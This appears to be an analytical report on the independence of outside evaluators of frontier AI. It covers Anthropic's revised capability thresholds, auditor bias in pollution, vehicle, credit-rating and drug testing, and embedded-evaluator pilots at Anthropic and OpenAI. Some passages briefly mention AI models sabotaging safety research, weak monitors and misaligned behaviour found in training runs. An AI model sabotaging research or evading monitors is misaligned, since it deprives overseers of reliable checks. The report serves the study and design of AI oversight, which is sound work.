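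The drawback is that the people in charge also decide what counts as crossing a line. Mowshowitz now expects developers to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. He thinks they would change the line or find another way to ignore the event if a harmless model technically crossed it, and would treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hadn't. This is sensible when a company has good judgment, but it offers little protection against a company with bad judgment, and outsiders can't use the published threshold to predict what either will do.

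### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

Developers are most likely to discover faults in a threshold when a model gets close to it, because that is when they first have to apply it. They also have the most to gain from changing it then. The timing of a change therefore can't show whether the motive was better science or convenience, so each change has to be judged on its content.

Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 against the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The new policy it adopted in February 2026 set the line at replacing all of its research scientists and engineers, and added dramatic acceleration as another way to cross. The addition was better science because it covered the route to danger that METR later criticised the risk report for missing, and in November it was the part of the threshold that Anthropic met. Raising the line from one junior employee to the whole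 research staff was much more convenient for Anthropic, because its tests had just become unable to rule out that a model had crossed the lower line. That line would have been a useful early warning, even if replacing a junior researcher is arguably not dangerous in itself, and Anthropic dropped it when a model might have been about to cross it.

In April, Anthropic specified that the doubling meant overall progress, not researchers' productivity. Overall progress is closer to the harm that worries people, but the choice also greatly affected the verdict. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled staff productivity. In October, informal Slack polls put the average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treats such estimates as very loose evidence, and its earlier experiments on software developers are a good reason to distrust them. Even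 so, under the productivity reading Anthropic would have had trouble denying that it had crossed the line. The scientific case for the April wording is stronger than the suspicion against it, but the company should have settled the meaning before it had survey results for one of the two readings.

The July revision is the hardest to judge. It excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to 70% of its old pace because the easy discoveries were gone, and with AI it runs at 150%. AI has then more than doubled progress compared with a world without it (150 ÷ 70 = 2.1), but progress is only 1.5 times as fast as it used to be, so the company has not crossed the line under the revised wording.

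The old pace is the right comparison if the danger is that AI will advance too quickly for safety research and governments to keep up. But if the danger is that a company will come to depend on AI systems to do its research, a world without AI is the better comparison, and the revision hides a warning. Anthropic says it fears both. The change took effect in the same month as the cut-off date for the August report, in which the company judged itself to be just under the line. Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion by publishing a verdict under both wordings.

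The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Naming a specific bottleneck gives testers something to measure, and expertise is a reasonable choice. Mowshowitz worries that the company will now overlook other ways a model could help. His worry has some merit, because this was the area where Anthropic admitted to "substantial uncertainty" in February, and the narrower definition reduces what the company has to rule out without reducing the danger.

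Anthropic also described the doubling in August as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the threat had arrived. Its worst scenario is a feedback loop in which AI progress within one year equals a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective computing power. A doubling is early compared with that. Whether the label is honest depends on what follows a warning, and in the 10 November filing Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

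Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since nobody would write a strict rule that could never be loosened. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he thinks companies should accept some real disadvantage to honour a threshold, even one they now believe is mistaken. OpenAI came close to doing this with Astra when it rated the model Critical under its old framework, though it could have waited for the rewritten one.

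## What happened in other industries when firms chose and paid their testers?

Testers in other industries have usually favoured the firms that chose and paid them, though by very different amounts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the readings that broke the legal limits. In New York, each extra competitor near a car-inspection station led the station to pass about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. Manufacturers' trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, however, gave much the same results as other trials.

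### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It is unusually relevant to capability tripwires because it tested a conflict of interest at a threshold. The auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, and the plant that paid them wanted a result below it.

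Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose the auditor and paid it directly. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings of the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

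Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

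- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

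Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. Under the old system, 73% of their particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. If plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or the regulator had set a limit that most plants could just meet, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass and high enough to look real.

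The table compares the two systems. The first three rows cover all pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

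The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did this by getting the same auditors to report more truthfully, rather than by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, where lying no longer helped it get work.

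The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings typically vary) when it began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked, and checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Reformers who copy only the central fund therefore have no good reason to expect an 80% improvement.

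Plants cut their pollution in response to the more truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is less certain than the size of the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

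Honest audits got the dirtiest plants to clean up, because those were the plants likely to face a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant more than ten times over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 1.5 times over, it did so less than 10% of the time.

### Car inspections: a fixed fee doesn't make a tester neutral

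A tester can have a reason to be lenient even when its fee doesn't depend on the result. Garages in New York State test cars' emissions for a price set by the government, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. But a garage mainly wants the repair work that a satisfied customer brings later. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage, make and model. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that with each extra competitor, roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. With five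 competitors it would be about five in a hundred, if the effect simply added up.

Nobody assigned competitors to stations at random, so the pattern could have an innocent cause. Drivers in busy areas might look after their cars better, or mechanics with other stations nearby might learn more about repairs. Those explanations are unlikely, partly because pass rates did not rise with nearby competition at stations that have no customers to lose. These stations test only the vehicles of the police force, university or utility that owns them.

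The other comparison uses a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also leaves several indicators unready until the car has been driven a good deal. The test allowed two unready indicators in cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older ones. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better drivers or better mechanics wouldn't produce a break at that model year. Bennett and colleagues make a strong case that competition for customers caused the leniency, though they never caught an individual garage cheating.

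New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more than established ones did. This suggests that having more testers may not lead to better tests.

### Bond ratings: bias, or better information?

The history of credit ratings is harder to interpret. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds instead, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until it made the same change in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

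*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors. After it switched to charging bond issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those of lower credit quality.

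The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, even though they look biased. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. An agency that works closely with a borrower may learn things that justify a higher rating, and this information could matter most for risky bonds, where outsiders know least. But better information doesn't explain as easily why ratings rose only where the fees were high. Closer contact may have improved the ratings on average while the prospect of fees pushed some of them up.

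Later research gives the suspicious reading some support. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities and found that an internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than the team with business responsibilities. Both teams worked for the same agency, so who paid the agency can't explain the difference.

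AI evaluators face the same trade-off between independence and information. METR learned far more about Anthropic's research from inside the company in 2026 than it could have learned outside, so findings more favourable than an outsider's wouldn't by themselves prove bias. Bond ratings are easier to check, because borrowers eventually default or repay, and researchers can then see whose ratings were right. Researchers may never be able to check in this way a judgment that a model is below a threshold for catastrophic misuse.

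### Drug trials: most of the bias came after the experiment

Drug companies pay for a large share of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical research network, combined evidence from 75 papers on whether this affects the results. Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independently funded trials were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

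The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the checks miss some kind of industry bias.

But the comparison mixes different drugs, and a company has good reason to pay for trials that it expects to favour its drug. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, compared 183 trials of statins, accounting for drug and dose, and found no systematic difference between sponsored and independent trials. The estimated difference in cholesterol was 1.77 milligrams per decilitre, with an interval from about −11 to 8, so a modest bias in either direction remains possible. Only 37 of the trials had no industry sponsor.

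*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found a different result for psychiatric drugs by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different funders. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in just one of three with other funding.

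Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005, although other rules and attitudes changed over the same period. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had gained an advantage through dosage, trial length or choice of patients. She confirmed that companies tend to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials exaggerates the bias.

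*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference is real, but it could reflect companies' influence over the results, their decision to pay in full for their most promising drugs, or both.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI evaluators take no fee from the developers they test, so they lack the most direct incentive that testers had in Gujarat. But the New York garages show that a tester can also favour a customer to win future business. For an AI evaluator, future business means the next invitation to test an unreleased model. METR has acknowledged that this kind of dependence influenced one of its reports.

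The small number of AI developers makes this dependence worse. A Gujarat auditor who angered one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic can no longer study a large part of its field.

The small number of testers partly reduces the pressure to be lenient, because a developer can't easily shop around for a lenient expert and people would notice if it dropped a well-known one. Duflo and colleagues point out that concentrated markets can give auditors more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight. The evidence from garages and rating agencies also suggests that adding testers could increase the pressure to be lenient if developers still choose them. The developers' promise to the White House to hire outside auditors may attract firms with no record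 in this work, and new garages responded most strongly to competition.

The biggest difference is that AI evaluations are harder to check. Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment and compare the two readings. AI evaluators have no settled method for checking each other's results this way. METR's figures for Anthropic's rate of progress and for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely with its assumptions. If a second team reported a different number, nobody could tell whether the first team had been biased or had just made a different reasonable choice. The second team would also need access from the same developer.

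Some AI tests are more like measuring a chimney's emissions, because a second team can repeat them. Two teams can run the same fixed set of hacking tasks on the same version of a model, with the same tools and token budget, and one team can confirm that another's jailbreak works. Repeat checks would make sense for these tests but would do little for vaguer thresholds, such as whether automation explains a "substantial" part of a company's progress.

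It is also harder to spot results that fall conveniently just below a threshold. Anthropic's August figure of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, would have been in the band that was suspicious in Gujarat, but so were 19% of the engineers' own particulate readings at plants under the old system. The pattern in Gujarat became convincing only because there were so many plants. AI has only a handful of developers and a few results near a threshold each year, so a single near miss is very weak evidence.

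False reporting is almost certainly less common in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell cheap paperwork that the regulator hardly looked at, whereas METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have published findings that embarrassed developers. The drug trials are a better comparison. Their sponsors mostly ran sound experiments, and the distortion came from selective reporting of the results. Developers' rights to redact evidence, or to leave a joint study without anyone knowing, could similarly distort what the public learns about AI systems, even when the evaluator's work is honest.

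The direction of any bias is less predictable in AI than in the other industries. The operator of a polluting plant always wants a low reading and a bond issuer wants a high rating, but AI developers and evaluators can have reasons to want either a low or a high score.

Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. More accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them, at least in the worst cases. Under most AI tripwires, the developer decides how to respond, so an honest evaluation might inform the public without changing what the company does.

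### Nobody has measured the bias of AI evaluators directly

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators' ties to developers change their results. Bak-Coleman's map of the ties doesn't measure their effect, and the two FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3 came from tests too different to compare.

A proper study would follow Oostrom's design. Evaluators with different ties would test the same model, with equal access and the same agreed method, and would publish every result. Even so, detecting a moderate bias would take years. Suppose one evaluator's ties lower its scores by 0.3 standard deviations, measured against the normal variation between two honest testers. Researchers would need nearly 90 pairs of tests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If five developers each released four major models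 a year, and both evaluators tested every one, that would take more than four years, during which the models and tests would change several times.

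## Which arrangements would make testers more independent?

A developer usually has the power to choose its outside tester, decide what the tester may see, limit what the tester publishes, and decide what to do about the result. It often supplies the tester with money or computing as well. Each of the main reform proposals would remove or weaken some of these powers. Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked them, so a reform that changes only one of these may achieve much less.

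Each of the last five rows of this table describes a typical design, because the details would depend on how lawmakers or the fund's founders wrote the rules.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can publish | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under AEF-1 | Developer | Anyone, if disclosed | Developer | Tester, within its contract | Developer |
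| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free computing from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, after redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | Varies, with no fee for Transluce | OpenAI | Testers, after redactions | OpenAI |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All developers, or the state | Developer | Tester | Developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Depends on the licence | The state, if a model fails |
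| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | Developer, as a condition of cover | Usually nobody | Insurer, indirectly, by refusing cover |
| Annual audits required by law | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Depends on the law | A regulator, if the law allows it |
| Government testing with power to block training | Government | Taxpayers, or a levy | Developer, under a legal duty | Government | Government |

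### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Disclosure rules leave the developer's powers mostly intact but require the tester to tell readers about them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares in the evaluator owned by a competitor of the developer. Its checklist covers more specific points, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR completed the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

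On 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman published a list of five loopholes in the standard:

- The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses a pending job offer, a recent job or a finished consulting contract.
- The standard stops the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so.
- It is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
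- It can't deal with an evaluator's hope of getting access again.
- It lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Other fields have already closed the first two gaps, which concern past interests and ties to competitors. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations count ties to the maker of a competing product when they write medical guidelines. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1 could adopt both rules in a few lines. A 48-month rule would have put Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR on the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, where Bak-Coleman found no mention of it.

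The job talks during METR's study of Anthropic are a weaker example. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, as AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably required. But a general duty depends on the evaluator recognising a conflict and being willing to mention it, so specific questions are most useful when the evaluator would otherwise overlook or withhold one.

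Disclosing donors' stakes would be harder. An evaluator can ask its donors which AI shares they own, but some will refuse to answer, and a small charity may not want to turn down their money. More disclosure would hardly help with evaluators' interest in future access, because everyone already knows they want to be invited back. The only real remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide which evaluators get access.

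### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer on an ongoing basis, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those.

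The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for such arrangements on 18 September. It says evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. Companies should admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, and evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

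Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to giving testers the access they need to be independent. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes three levels of access that Anthropic set out in October. At the first level, an evaluator sees only what Anthropic decides it needs for a narrow investigation, and can publish only with the company's approval. At the second, it sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove information in certain categories. METR's six-person team is at the third level, with publication rights similar to those at the second and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

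The team normally can't see the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models, though Anthropic can make exceptions. Anthropic says that METR might leak this information by accident because it also works with other companies, and that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. Anthropic also requires METR to keep the team's work separate from the rest of its staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning against the full evidence.

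SecureBio worked under terms closer to the first level. For a review published in July, it received Anthropic's unredacted February risk report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings of "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, and low with substantial uncertainty for new ones.

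Even limited access can change an evaluator's mind. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report for METR, they saw a private version with examples of past worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded. According to Akinai, this led them to rate two ways models might sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitors as weaker, than the public version suggested. They agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards worked. They also recommended that Anthropic publish four of the details it had withheld. Anthropic had the right to block publication of all this, but allowed it.

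In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots OpenAI announced on 16 November offer much narrower access. Transluce, one of the evaluators taking part, wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

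The rules on talking to employees are even stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

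Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or speaking loosely, but it gives OpenAI the most control over remarks that employees would make only in private. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

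Transluce faces a different restriction, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A tripwire for automated AI research would be most useful for those models. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take unresolved disputes directly to the committee. This meets much of the forum's condition about boards, but if the committee disagrees with Transluce, the public may never find out.

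METR's assignment at OpenAI is broader than the other assessors' in one important way. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It can examine versions of the model saved during training, as well as records of the model's actions and the monitors' alerts. If METR finds something alarming while related training continues, OpenAI could still respond in time, but METR couldn't force it to.

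Mowshowitz is right to welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them, and he is also right that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a cooling-off period could close part of the gap that AEF-1 leaves around job offers.

### Can Anthropic's guest be a check on Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objected in September that the comparison fails because bank examiners work for the government. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's staff know that the company can remove them. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges would have preferred Anthropic to sign a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond the right to publish.

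Anthropic hadn't announced its detailed terms when Gyges wrote this. The company answered part of the objection when it gave up its veto in October, because METR can now publish a warning that Anthropic would rather suppress. But METR still can't order a halt, and Anthropic still makes the final decision about which redactions are permitted. Anthropic used a broader redaction right in November to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The objection about authority still holds. The one about staff numbers is less convincing, because six people with good access can answer a specific question, even if they can't supervise a whole company.

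Defenders of the pilots reply that nobody has yet worked out the methods a law would need. There are no industry standards for what an embedded evaluator should see or how it should report a problem. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns, to help establish best practices. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims, by 15 December, to propose ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

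This reply is a good argument for running pilots. For example, a legislator who wanted to guarantee access to internal messages would benefit from knowing how often such messages changed an evaluator's conclusions, and how much the access reduced employees' privacy. Transluce has promised to publish refused requests, which should provide some of that evidence. But the reply doesn't show that a pilot already constrains the company, and a law copied from the pilots could preserve their worst terms. If companies' lawyers draft the first contracts, company control over redactions may come to seem normal.

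A developer could give up some of its power over its testers without waiting for a law. Anthropic, for instance, could sign a three-year contract with METR that it could end early only for a serious breach, as determined by an arbitrator. The contract could also require Anthropic to publish its reasons for any removal. METR still couldn't stop a training run, but it would have much less reason to soften a report in order to be invited back.

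### Cotra wants evidence, not only verdicts

Embedded evaluators may see everything and publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research favours this arrangement for checks on training. It says a third party can also gather scarce expertise on scheming in one place and use it at several developers, but acknowledges that this works only if outside assessments become normal, rather than a special arrangement with one cooperative company.

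Cotra thinks much talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an agreed way to check it, and AI companies offer neither for the risk of losing control of AI. They report scores on alignment tests, for example, but it's hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing explanations, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

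Part of Cotra's argument for publication is that developers could learn from each other. Researchers at one company read other companies' public reports to see how they train and monitor their models, but those reports usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. Publishing that detail would avoid the need for private exchanges between companies. Such exchanges might seem safer, but Cotra says people have tried them and found them very difficult, because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing detailed information.

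Outside scientists would also have different incentives. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a developer's employees from moving fast. Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept its judgment on every difficult scientific question.

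Cotra's approach of publishing the underlying evidence does more than any disclosure form to reduce the harm from a friendly evaluator. A disclosure can tell readers that METR's staff have friends at Anthropic, but readers need the data to look for any effect on a verdict. However, publishing the evidence requires the developer's consent or a legal duty, and a developer facing demands for more publication can respond by showing evaluators less. A law could address this by guaranteeing access separately from publication, so that qualified evaluators could still see information too sensitive to publish.

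### Changing who pays, and who chooses

Akinai reports that Anthropic wants a pooled fund or government to eventually pay for embedded evaluation. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, which conflicts with the forum's condition that testers have no other significant business with the company they test. Anthropic is also discussing some embedded trials that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves.

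A pooled fund wouldn't have to be very expensive. For example, paying for 20 evaluators at each of five developers, at $400,000 a year per person, would cost $40 million a year, which a 0.1% levy on $40 billion of combined revenue would cover. The fund's rules would matter more than its size. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could stop paying after a harsh report, and if developers controlled the board, they could jointly favor lenient testers. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid both problems, and multi-year grants would protect an evaluator that had recently displeased a developer. The fund's evaluators would still need a legal right of access.

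Governments could license private verifiers instead of doing all the testing themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The independent verification organisations that Kalkar and colleagues discuss are a similar idea. Private firms could change their methods faster than a civil service and pay their staff more.

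Developers would still choose among the licence-holders, so a verifier could win business by being slightly more lenient than its rivals, as New York's garages did. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only after discovering the leniency, and a wrong verdict about a catastrophic risk may stay hidden until it's too late. The government would therefore need to repeat some of the tests itself. If it repeated 20% of the judgments, as the researchers did with readings in Gujarat, a developer facing 48 judgments a year would have about ten of them checked. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, which would remove the reason to compete on leniency.

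Under compulsory insurance, the tester would lose money if it were too lenient. The law would require developers to buy cover for the harm their models cause, and the insurer would inspect each model before setting a price. Some people in the field are already building this kind of business. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose initials appear in the name of the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents.

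Insurance should work fairly well for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, such as data leaks by AI agents. It works badly for catastrophes, because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the policy pays up to $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A test that halved the risk would, on average, save society $500 million a year and the insurer $500,000. A profit-seeking insurer would therefore pay for far too little testing. Insurers have no natural reason to publish what they find, since the information helps their competitors.

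Illinois's SB 315, signed into law in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This is a clear improvement on voluntary testing, because these developers can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite anyone.

Requiring audits doesn't by itself make the auditors independent, however. Gujarat had required annual audits for well over a decade before the experiment, and the auditors still falsified their reports because the plants chose and paid them. Much will depend on how Illinois defines independence and whether anyone checks the auditors' work.

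An annual audit can establish whether, over the past year, a company ran the evaluations it promised, kept its logs and followed its own approval process, but it is too slow for deciding whether a new model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, and three months later AISI was reporting on Astra's successor. An auditor who arrived the following summer might be examining decisions about models that OpenAI no longer used.

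### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Only a government can order an unwilling developer to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November 2026, proposes legislation that would give the government that power. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

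Testers would need different information if the government could block training. Before a run starts, there is no model to test, so the government would have to rely on earlier models, forecasts and the developer's safety plans. During the run, it could use tests of saved versions of the model, provided somebody was there to carry them out. Embedded evaluators would suit this system because they could send evidence to an official with the power to act on it. They would need to report directly to that official, though, or the developer could delay bad news by disputing redactions.

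The waiting period needs less judgment about the model's abilities than a threshold does. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and normally uses it at once to build the next. With a 90-day wait, it would lose the model's help for about half of each cycle. The government would still have to define "much stronger", and inspectors would have to check that staff weren't using the model early. They could do this with access logs far more reliably than a benchmark can measure how much AI speeds up research.

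David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion has some basis. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, so a law based on its arrangements would require fewer changes from it than from most competitors.

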